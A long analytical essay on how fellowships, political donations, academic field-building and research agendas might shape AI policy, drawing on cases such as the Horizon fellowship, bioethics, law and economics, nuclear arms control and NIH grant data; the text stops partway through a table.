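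Some of the Federalist Society's founders had junior jobs in the Reagan administration within a few years of its founding. The largest effects came much later, when Donald Trump filled three Supreme Court seats between 2017 and 2020 from lists that Leonard Leo, a senior figure in the society, had helped compile. By then the society was more than 35 years old.

The society's own effect is hard to estimate. Many of its members were ambitious conservatives who would have become judges anyway, and Republican presidents would have wanted conservative judges even if the society hadn't existed. Its main contribution may have been helping presidents identify lawyers who shared their views, rather than changing what those lawyers thought. That would still be a real effect, but an organisation concerned with AI could copy it only if a future government wanted what the organisation offered.

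Both cases took longer than the 10 to 15 years that people usually allow for cultivating future decision-makers. A programme that began in 2026 and took as long as the Chilean exchange would shape policy in 2045, seven years after Ord's median date for transformative AI.

### Fellowships in Washington

Programmes that put AI specialists into junior government posts may produce results faster. The best known is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 as a project of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements lasting one or two years (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). Applicants need no policy experience. According to a listing at Rutgers University, those accepted receive ten weeks of part-time training and then a salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000. They have worked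 at the White House, the Department of War, Senate committees and think tanks.

Such posts can bring influence quickly because Congress has few technical experts. Law clerks are a useful comparison because they work closely with someone powerful, even though they are young and stay for only about a year. Ash and colleagues cite research by Bonica and colleagues, who found that a change in the ideology of a Supreme Court justice's clerks sometimes shifts the justice's votes.

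Horizon has grown fast. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reported more than 50 fellows, and a later Horizon job advert on MisuJob reported more than 100. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* quotes Horizon's 2025 review as saying that all its programmes together had helped more than 150 people move into emerging technology policy in three years. That total includes fellows as well as people who received other kinds of help, so adding the number of fellows to it would count them twice.

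Horizon also reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy or government, a figure repeated in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). One fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had become a permanent employee there by October 2023.

TechCongress, an older programme, has placed technologists with members of Congress and committees since 2016. One fellow, Christopher Soghoian, joined the office of Senator Ron Wyden and stayed as an adviser. He was already a well-known privacy researcher at the American Civil Liberties Union, so his career also shows why it is hard to measure what a fellowship adds.

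### Would the fellows have risen anyway?

If a fellowship selects capable people who want to work in government, many of them would probably end up there anyway. A high placement rate is therefore compatible with the fellowship having a large effect or almost none.

Suppose 90 of every 100 fellows enter policy careers. The fellowship has added 60 if only 30 would have done so without it, but only 10 if 80 would have. To estimate how many would have entered anyway, an evaluator could follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, or choose fellows by lottery among equally good finalists and follow those not chosen. The evaluator should record what jobs both groups hold five years later and what they achieved in them, since a policy career is only an intermediate goal.

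Even this comparison would not show whether a fellow had filled a post that another AI expert would have taken, leaving the number of experts in government the same. This matters less when an outside organisation pays the salary, because the office may gain a staff member it could not otherwise afford. But the fellow still makes a difference only if their advice differs from what the office would have received without them.

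Founders Pledge makes a reasonable case for Horizon, pointing to the shortage of technical staff in government, the slow hiring and low pay there, and Horizon's success in securing good placements. These facts make a real effect plausible, but they do not measure it. Horizon's figures describe careers rather than changes in policy, and its first fellows have had too little time to reach the most senior posts. The fellowship is best thought of as a fairly fast way to supply advisers, who may gain more influence in the 2030s.

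### Backing candidates

Politicians can make decisions that advisers can only recommend, and some gain influence over AI policy soon after entering office. Alex Bores, a former software engineer, first won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He sponsored the RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. The governor signed it in December 2025, about three years after Bores took office.

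Picking future decision-makers is difficult. In 2022 a political committee funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI governance and wanted to prevent pandemics. He lost by a wide margin, and the outside money became an issue in the campaign.

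Donors also face a version of the selection problem. Candidates who raise more money tend to win, but donors prefer to support likely winners. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt compared repeat House races between the same two candidates, which held most of their personal strengths and weaknesses constant. He found that spending had very little effect on the result. Money may matter more in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot choose by party.

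Political spending on AI now far exceeds spending on the Flynn campaign. Leading the Future, a committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes what it considers excessive state regulation, and chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sums are for the whole 2026 campaign, so they do not show how much any candidate received.

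Most of this money is spent on winning current elections, and very little goes toward developing junior politicians. It may still influence people early in their careers, who can see which positions attract support and which attract a well-funded opponent. Donors can support a promising newcomer more cheaply in a local or state race, but most newcomers will probably never reach an office that matters for AI.

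### Is this a legitimate way to gain influence?

Critics of these programmes object that they give wealthy donors hidden influence over public decisions. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. AI or biosecurity fellows worked in the offices of the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow came directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI companies.

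Bordelon also described financial and personal links between the funder and AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the largest companies and that the focus on extinction was drawing attention away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy.

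In the article, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He thought using Horizon as an intermediary suggested an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy.

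Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or tell fellows which congressional office to join. He said Horizon was now independent of Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation, said it had played no active role in selecting, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were consulting for it. He rejected the claim that money motivated its work and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz said he would put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Both organisations pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science fund similar fellows.

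The offices also defended the arrangement. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's fellow always worked under senior staff, and Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said Young's fellow had little to do with AI. Zwetsloot argued that government should ideally employ enough experts of its own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

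These replies answer some of the criticism. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, yet Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The funding was less transparent. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent since its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from the foundation. Bordelon also found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

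Horizon could easily meet Skaggs's demand by publishing the names of its funders, the amounts they give and any recent links between its fellows and AI companies. Stretton's rule would be much more disruptive, since offices want AI specialists to work on AI. A compromise would be to keep fellows from working on bills that would directly affect a company in which a major funder has a stake.

*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published a week after Bordelon's article, reported that most of a group of new, well-funded AI policy organisations had links to effective altruism. After 2023, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's objection and noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

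### Does seeking influence create opponents?

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples included raising large sums, gaining influence in governments, recruiting students, and favouring people worried about AI risk when hiring and making grants. He did not accuse its members of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody can achieve much without some power. But outsiders can't easily check people's motives, so they often judge a plan by who would gain power from it.

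Ngo expected such plans to provoke opposition and to become harder to carry out, because people who are very good at winning political fights will join in as more people realise that control over AI matters. Leading the Future's fundraising fits that prediction, but commercial interests and the prospect of new laws would probably have produced a political committee like this even if nobody had funded a fellowship.

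He recommended more work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people about AI and preventing any group from gaining too much power. He also wanted the community to care more about decision-makers' competence and less about whether they already worry about AI risk, because the dangers will become obvious to more people as the technology improves. This second recommendation depends on warning signs appearing early enough for competent officials to respond.

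One reader later scored the practical value of Ngo's post at zero. The reader argued that AI safety was bound to become a partisan issue in the United States once voters cared about it, whatever its supporters did, unless the country changed its electoral system. On this view, advocates had to choose between keeping the subject obscure and accepting polarisation in order to get laws passed. Ngo's advice could still reduce the hostility, even if it could not prevent it.

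Manne's course for judges is a partial example of what Ngo recommends. Manne admitted judges in order of application, partly to avoid accusations of targeting particular judges for his donors, and he invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones. The *Washington Post* still ran a critical story in 1980 about the course's corporate funding. George Priest, a regular instructor, also observed that the liberals had to teach topics on which their politics made little difference. The openness probably helped the course survive for more than twenty years, and it made the teaching more credible to the judges.

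Some AI fellowships choose people for competence, accept applicants with many different views, and leave them free to reach their own conclusions. This makes a programme easier to defend against critics, but it also gives donors less reason to expect any particular policy in return. Donors who want better-informed decisions should accept this, while those who want votes for a specific bill would do better to campaign for it openly.

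## Can a new academic field be founded within a decade?

Courses and fellowships can only pass on what somebody already knows. *Field-building*, the work of founding or enlarging a field of study, tries to add to that knowledge. In successful cases, field-builders assembled a community of experts within ten years, and those experts sometimes shaped a law or a treaty in that time. By then, the subject had still not become a normal part of university teaching.

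### How a topic becomes a field

A field begins when people in different disciplines realise they are working on the same problem. They meet, publish and settle on shared terms. Someone then pays a few of them to work on the problem full time, usually at a new centre, because existing departments have other priorities. The centre trains newcomers, and a journal or regular conference gives them somewhere to present their work. Once those newcomers hold permanent posts and teach their own students, the field no longer depends on its founders or first donors.

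*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examines how several fields began. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for its funding of research on AI risk. He looked most closely at bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, and relied on Steven Teles's history for the field of law and economics. The dates below are approximate.

| Step | Bioethics | Law and economics |
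|---|---|---|
| First meetings and papers | Early 1960s | 1940s and 1950s |
| First leading journal | 1971 | 1958 |
| First major centre | 1969 | 1974 |
| Organised training | 1971–73 | 1971 |
| Standard textbook | 1979 | 1973 |
| Routine teaching | 1984, when 84% of US medical schools required a course | 1986–89, when centres opened at many elite law schools |

Law and economics had a journal 16 years before it had a law-school centre, while bioethics had a centre first. Each field became routinely taught 12 to 15 years after its centre opened. At this pace, a field that opened its first centre in 2026 would be routinely taught between 2038 and 2041, no earlier than Ord's median date for transformative AI.

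Influence on policy can come sooner. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, the second major bioethics centre, opened at Georgetown University in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early recruits wrote the Belmont Report, which set out ethical principles for American research on human subjects and appeared in 1978, nine years after the first centre opened.

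### Why some fields grow faster than others

Bioethicists advanced quickly because American doctors had left medical ethics to them. From the 1960s onward, new treatments such as heart transplants raised hard moral questions. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The American Medical Association regarded ethics largely as a matter for each doctor's judgement. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s, they turned to the philosophers and theologians who had been studying these questions full time.

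Muehlhauser takes this explanation from the historian Robert Baker, who supports it by comparison with Europe. Doctors there faced the same new technologies, but their professional bodies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence.

A small group can establish itself as the experts for far less money when no other group already holds that role, which helps explain why the cost of building a field varies so much. Muehlhauser estimates that donors and public funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on geriatrics, the medicine of old age, which already had its own journals and textbooks when the foundation made it a priority in the early 1980s. Hartford also paid to train doctors, nurses and social workers across the country, so the totals aren't strictly comparable.

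Funders mostly paid for unsurprising things, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, and Muehlhauser found that these often worked. Events outside a funder's control could matter as much. The share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17% to 53% between 1965 and 1970. Large foundations helped start many environmental groups, but they probably had little to do with most of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day.

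It also helps if a field's conclusions suit people with money. Neoliberalism, the movement for freer markets and smaller government, grew from a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 to the dominant economic view in the United States and Britain by about 1980. Muehlhauser thinks the support of big business may have been the main reason it spread. A field whose conclusions would slow down rich companies cannot expect the same support.

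Two of Muehlhauser's cases went badly. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought public attention before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then worked to keep them out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional society to exclude anyone who practised cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

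AI safety risked the same fate. Nick Bostrom's popular book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before most of the technical research, and many machine-learning researchers dismissed it. The field recovered partly because some of them began working on the problem.

These histories are a poor guide to the odds of success. Muehlhauser chose cases partly for their similarity to AI risk and partly because good sources existed, and few people write histories of fields that never got started. He also spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics.

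### Law and economics

Law and economics was based at one university, Chicago, for its first decades. A foundation, with help from the economist Friedrich Hayek, paid to bring Aaron Director there, and he and a few colleagues began applying economic reasoning to legal rules. Discoveries were easy because hardly anyone had tried this before. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he won tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

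Henry Manne, who also ran a course for judges, turned this research programme into a field. He ran seminars that taught economics to law professors, so established teachers could take up the subject before a new generation was trained. He also raised money for economists to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools.

The John M. Olin Foundation then paid to spread the subject. Between 1985 and 1989, it and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other law schools felt pressure to keep up, and Stanford, Columbia, Berkeley and several more opened their own between 1986 and 1989. This final expansion was quick and cheap because the field already had forty years of research, a textbook and trained teachers. A donor who spent five years funding programmes in a field without that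 groundwork would probably achieve less.

### Nuclear arms control, 1960 to 1972

Experts on nuclear arms control influenced governments much faster. In the 1950s, most people who wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war called for disarmament. A group of American scientists and strategists made the more modest proposal that two enemies could keep most of their weapons but agree on limits that made a surprise attack less tempting. Carter later explained in *Emerging Themes in Nuclear Arms Control* that such agreements are possible only if each side gives up hope of winning the arms race but still fears that the other might win it. He added that these ideas seem obvious in hindsight.

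The experts applied this reasoning to missile defence and reached the surprising conclusion that a treaty banning most defences could make two rival countries safer. If each country can strike back after being attacked, neither gains by attacking first. A good defence weakens that balance, because its owner might hope to destroy most of the enemy's missiles in a first strike and shoot down the rest. The enemy will then build more missiles to get through.

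The main steps took twelve years:

- **1960:** The American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a summer study on arms control, and its journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to the subject.
- **1961:** Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. Jerome Wiesner, a contributor to the *Daedalus* issue, became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
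- **1963:** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- **1964:** American scientists urged limits on missile defence at a meeting with Soviet colleagues, most of whom were unconvinced.
- **1967:** Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it.
- **1969:** Formal talks on limiting strategic weapons began.
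- **1972:** The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each of them only two defended sites.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) gives the experts a large share of the credit. He points out that no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories instead of experience. In his account, which resembles natural selection, the experts produced a range of ideas, American politics selected some of them, and the selected ideas reached Moscow through meetings between scientists.

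The experts disagreed about a great deal, including whether weapons were themselves a cause of tension or the real cause was the clash of national interests. They could work together because they supported the same first steps. Adler says they also did the practical work of negotiation, such as proposing ways to verify an agreement, planning how to review it and persuading Congress to support it.

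Peter Haas calls a network like this an *epistemic community*. In his *Introduction* (1992) to the journal issue that carried Adler's article, he argues that such experts can change what governments believe their interests to be. This claim is stronger, and harder to prove, than the claim that they give useful advice.

The Soviet change of mind has another explanation. In 1967 the United States announced that it would build its own missile defence, and in 1969 the plan narrowly survived in the Senate. Soviet leaders then faced an expensive race against a richer rival, so they had good reason to trade away their own system. The ideas probably affected the form of the treaty more than they affected either country's willingness to sign one. The need to save money does not fully explain why the two governments limited defences so tightly while keeping large numbers of offensive missiles.

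The experts also had a long head start. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested some of the main ideas about ten years before they became popular. Many participants had built nuclear weapons or worked at RAND, so they already had jobs, reputations and security clearances. They did not need to finish doctorates before officials would listen. Some of the field's academic institutions came only after the treaty, including Harvard's programme on science and international affairs in 1973 and the journal *International Security* in 1976.

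Arms control is therefore good evidence that established experts can influence policy within a few years of taking up a new problem, but weak evidence for a plan that starts with undergraduates.

### How many people work on AI safety?

In 2014 only a few organisations studied how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The two oldest were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico brought their researchers together with leading machine-learning scientists. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants.

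The best public count of people working on AI safety is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which lists organisations in the field and estimates how many full-time equivalents each employs (two half-time workers make one).

| Year | Estimate | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A few dozen | 80,000 Hours, looking back |
| 2022 | 400: 300 technical, 100 other | McAleese, staff at known organisations |
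| 2025 | 1,100: 600 technical, 500 other | McAleese, staff at a longer list of organisations |
| 2025 | More than 1,000 | 80,000 Hours |

The rise from 400 to 1,100 implies growth of about 40% a year. That is probably too high, because the 2025 list includes some older organisations missing from the 2022 count. McAleese's fitted curves, which cover 2010 to 2025, give about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest. Those figures are probably too low, because the curves treat each organisation as if it had always been its present size. Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, counts as 30 people from 2010 onward. This inflates the early totals and makes the later growth look slower.

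McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and made what he calls an intuitive guess at their size. Readers found errors in both directions. McAleese had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley at 10 people, but a researcher there counted about 18. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese listed there worked on transformative AI. The count also leaves out academics who study AI safety outside groups that use the name, and it probably misses many Chinese researchers. 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand full-time workers could therefore be right under a broader definition.

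The field is small by any of these counts. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI developers between January 2010 and February 2026. Employers can post the same job many times, so this is not a count of people, but safety researchers are clearly a tiny fraction of those who build AI. 80,000 Hours says the AI industry is still growing faster than the safety field.

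McAleese's list also shows how much AI safety differs from an ordinary academic discipline. More than three-quarters of the technical organisations on it date from 2021 or later. Even on a generous count, only about a fifth of the technical staff work in university research groups, and most of the rest work at nonprofits, companies and government institutes. Working outside universities lets the field grow quickly, because a nonprofit can hire people without doctorates and doesn't have to wait for a professorship to open. It also leaves much of the field dependent on a few donors, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving.

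### Do training programmes create new researchers?

Much of the recent growth has come through short training programmes. MATS, which Stanford students started as a part-time project, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, mostly for people considering a career in it. Both began in 2021.

MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation. In a 2026 review of field-building careers, 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot, which has a wider reach, has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time jobs in AI safety.

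BlueDot's figure is hard to reconcile with McAleese's. If both used the same definition of an AI safety job, BlueDot's former students would make up about 90% of the field he counted in 2025. Some of them took jobs after his count, but BlueDot is probably also using a looser definition.

As with the Washington fellowships, people who enter the field after a course might have done so anyway. 80,000 Hours cautiously estimates that if BlueDot's courses made each of those 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to enter the field, they still produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, with a staff of seven. The 10% is an assumption, and at 2% the result would be 20 careers, which might still justify the work of seven people if those careers last. The result is much less impressive once other programmes get a share of the credit, because many people take a BlueDot course, then get career advice,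 then join a fellowship.

Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and more than 60% named a particular field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of work. This is evidence that such projects matter to the people who stay, but the survey could not reach people who were put off by a bad introduction.

The number of trainees has grown faster than the number of people who can supervise them. According to 80,000 Hours, the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. That is nearly twice the workforce McAleese counted a year earlier. Many fellowships still accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers say they lack experienced researchers who can work independently and guide beginners.

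Money can expand a training programme within months, but good mentors take years to develop. A field-builder with little time might therefore do more by persuading senior researchers in nearby fields to switch, as Manne did with law professors. They could also become a research manager, a role that involves helping others plan and finish their projects and does not require being an outstanding researcher. 80,000 Hours reports that field-building organisations struggle to fill their own posts, partly because most trainees want to do research.

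### How Allan Dafoe helped found AI governance

AI governance is the study of how laws, institutions and agreements should guide AI development. When Ord met the political scientist Allan Dafoe around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found this field, and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. Ord now says the field has hundreds of practitioners whom many governments want to consult.

Allan Dafoe gave the field a clear problem. His talk slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, defined it as devising global norms, policies and institutions to ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. He was then at Yale and the Future of Humanity Institute, where he later directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He also wrote an influential research agenda, and Lawfare's biography, *Allan Dafoe*, lists building the field among his research subjects. GovAI trained newcomers, and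 McAleese estimates that it had 40 staff by 2025.

McAleese found that the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Anyone can add that label to their profile, so part of the rise may come from researchers who renamed their existing work.

Dafoe's share of the credit is unproven. Ord, who worked at the same institute, offers the story as an example of how a slow project can pay off. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments would have hired people to work on AI policy even if Dafoe had never left political science. McAleese's total also includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 30 at the Ada Lovelace and AI Now institutes, which have their own histories and concerns.

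The most likely effect of the early work was that some trained people were available when demand rose. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, about seven years after Dafoe began. The bioethicists had benefited in the same way from studying their subject before courts and commissions asked for their help. This suggests that a field-builder should choose a question that few people are studying but officials will soon have to answer, and start before it becomes urgent. Someone who started a general AI governance programme in 2026 would have many more competitors than Dafoe had.

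### When an institute closes

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. It said the faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. This is the institute's side of the story, but it points to a risk that more donations could not have removed, because a university department can prevent a centre from using them.

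Much of the institute's work survived because people had already moved elsewhere. GovAI became an independent nonprofit in 2021, three years before the closure. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and other former staff founded or joined AI safety groups. Some work also continued at Oxford, where Forethought's profile page lists Toby Ord as a senior researcher. McAleese estimated that the institute had 10 technical staff, in a field that by then employed hundreds.

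Oxford's Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025 after about seven years. Its philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources, including how much weight to give people who will live in the distant future. Their papers are still used, and in 2025 Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, a large collection edited by people who had worked at the institute. But the field lost one of the few places where a young philosopher or economist could specialise in these questions without leaving academia.

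An independent organisation can collapse when its main donor leaves, so it is not always safer than one inside a university. The independent Hastings Center and the university-based Kennedy Institute have both lasted more than fifty years. For a founder who expects to need only ten years, the freedom to hire matters more than permanence, because a four-year hiring freeze would use up almost half of that time.

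### Did the field speed up AI?

Some critics argue that AI safety has done more harm than good because it encouraged people to build the technology it warned about. The founders of DeepMind met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference run by the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Worries about AI risk also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, might have done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

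Safety research also made AI products more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them on safety teams, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which followed instructions. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, has argued that developers would soon have found something similar anyway, and that safety researchers needed the method before they could tackle harder problems.

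80,000 Hours acknowledges the objection that the field may have sped up AI by advertising its economic potential, or slowed political agreement by becoming associated with liberal politics. It replies that someone who thinks most current safety work is harmful can still build up the parts they consider beneficial. This is reasonable advice for choosing a project, but it doesn't settle whether the field has done net harm so far. It also assumes that field-builders can predict what their students will do, when a course on how advanced models work can prepare people for a job making those models more powerful.

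Defenders of the field can make the stronger argument that large companies already had the money, chips and commercial incentive to develop AI, and that the Google researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, were not trying to make AI safe. Companies led by people who took the risks seriously also hired safety teams and sometimes gave outsiders access, as Anthropic did for METR. Whether this outweighs the added competition depends on how those companies compare with whoever would otherwise have led the industry, which nobody can observe.

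The field probably did speed up some AI progress, mainly by helping to start companies and much less through its published research. Even a modest acceleration could do harm. If transformative AI arrived a year sooner, everyone preparing for it would lose the last year, when the field would have had the most people and the best models to study.

The objection applies more strongly to the field-building of 2010 to 2015 than to a programme starting in 2026, because investors no longer need safety researchers to tell them that AI could be powerful. A new programme is more likely to speed up AI by training people who then join a company's capabilities teams. Its organisers can reduce that risk by teaching skills with less commercial use, such as treaty verification, and by publishing where their former students work, including those who left AI safety.

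## Does setting a research agenda change what researchers do?

A research agenda is a document that lists open problems in a subject, written to persuade people to work on them. A few people can write one in a year or so, which makes it much cheaper than founding an institute. Agendas seem to change what some researchers study, mainly newcomers and those whose work was already close to the new problem. Getting established scientists to move further from their existing work takes a lot of money.

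### How an agenda works

A research agenda breaks a general worry about AI into problems small enough for one person to start on, and a good one suggests the first experiment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed building a speech-recognition system that could tell when noise or an unfamiliar accent was making it unreliable. A student could begin that project without first deciding whether AI will ever become more intelligent than people.

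An agenda also gives newcomers an overview of the subject. Dafoe wrote *AI Governance* (2018) partly for this purpose, though he warned that getting up to speed could still take several months. Funders can turn an agenda's list of problems into a call for proposals. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas it had chosen.

Authors from leading institutions can also make a topic respectable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and co-authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that people could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to needless speculation. After the cool reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, this framing gave students a safer way to raise the subject with a supervisor.

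Some agendas spread by argument, because researchers find the problems interesting or important, and others spread through funding. Argument costs little and its effects can outlast a grant, but it reaches only people who are free to choose their topics. Funding can attract people who don't share the funder's aim, though some will just relabel what they were already doing. There is much better evidence on the effects of funding than on those of argument.

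### What it costs to move a scientist

The economist Kyle Myers studied NIH, which funds medical research in the US. NIH lets most scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues calls for research on particular topics. A typical call sets aside $2–3 million for something fairly narrow, such as brain tumours in children (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*). Each scientist then has to decide whether the money is worth changing direction for.

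Myers paired roughly 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have entered, which gave 20 million pairs. An algorithm scored how similar each call was to the scientist's earlier papers. Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* sets out the model, which in simplified form is:

chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money on offer) + δ × (expected rivals) + other factors

Comparing the effects of similarity and money shows how much extra funding makes up for a less familiar topic. More funding also attracts more applicants, so a model that ignored competition would underestimate the effect of money. Accounting for competition raises that estimate by about 70–90% in the versions of the model reported in the appendix.

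Even so, money mattered much less than similarity. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. That increase is an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of his working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

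One standard deviation is a small change. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Changes of 30% in a scientist's work are common in the data, but Myers estimated that inducing one would cost about $4 million, which is more than any of NIH's common grants pays.

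He also checked whether the grants changed what winners did by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

These prices may not apply to AI. One piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes topic may have to replace it. AI researchers can often keep the same computers, but companies may offer them far higher salaries to work on something else. NIH staff also said they used calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. If scientists had been avoiding those topics for other reasons, Myers's figure is too high for an average topic. It may still be about right for AI safety funders, because they are usually trying to fill gaps too.

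If Myers's price applied, a funder with $40 million could get eight established scientists to change direction slightly for five years, at an extra $1 million a year each. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, the same money would support 80 students for five years, and they have little earlier work to abandon. But students need supervisors and take years to become independent. Myers (2020) also found in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

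A funder with little time should therefore look for experienced researchers who are already close to the problem. It could fund their switch directly by paying for six months of reading or for new equipment. Myers knew of no major funder that offered a grant for changing a laboratory's focus. The effect he found was temporary, but it would last long enough for someone who expects transformative AI within five years.

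In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics about hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes. Only those with tenure said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks, and they might act differently with real grants.

### *Concrete Problems* after ten years

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

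| Problem | What the robot might do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
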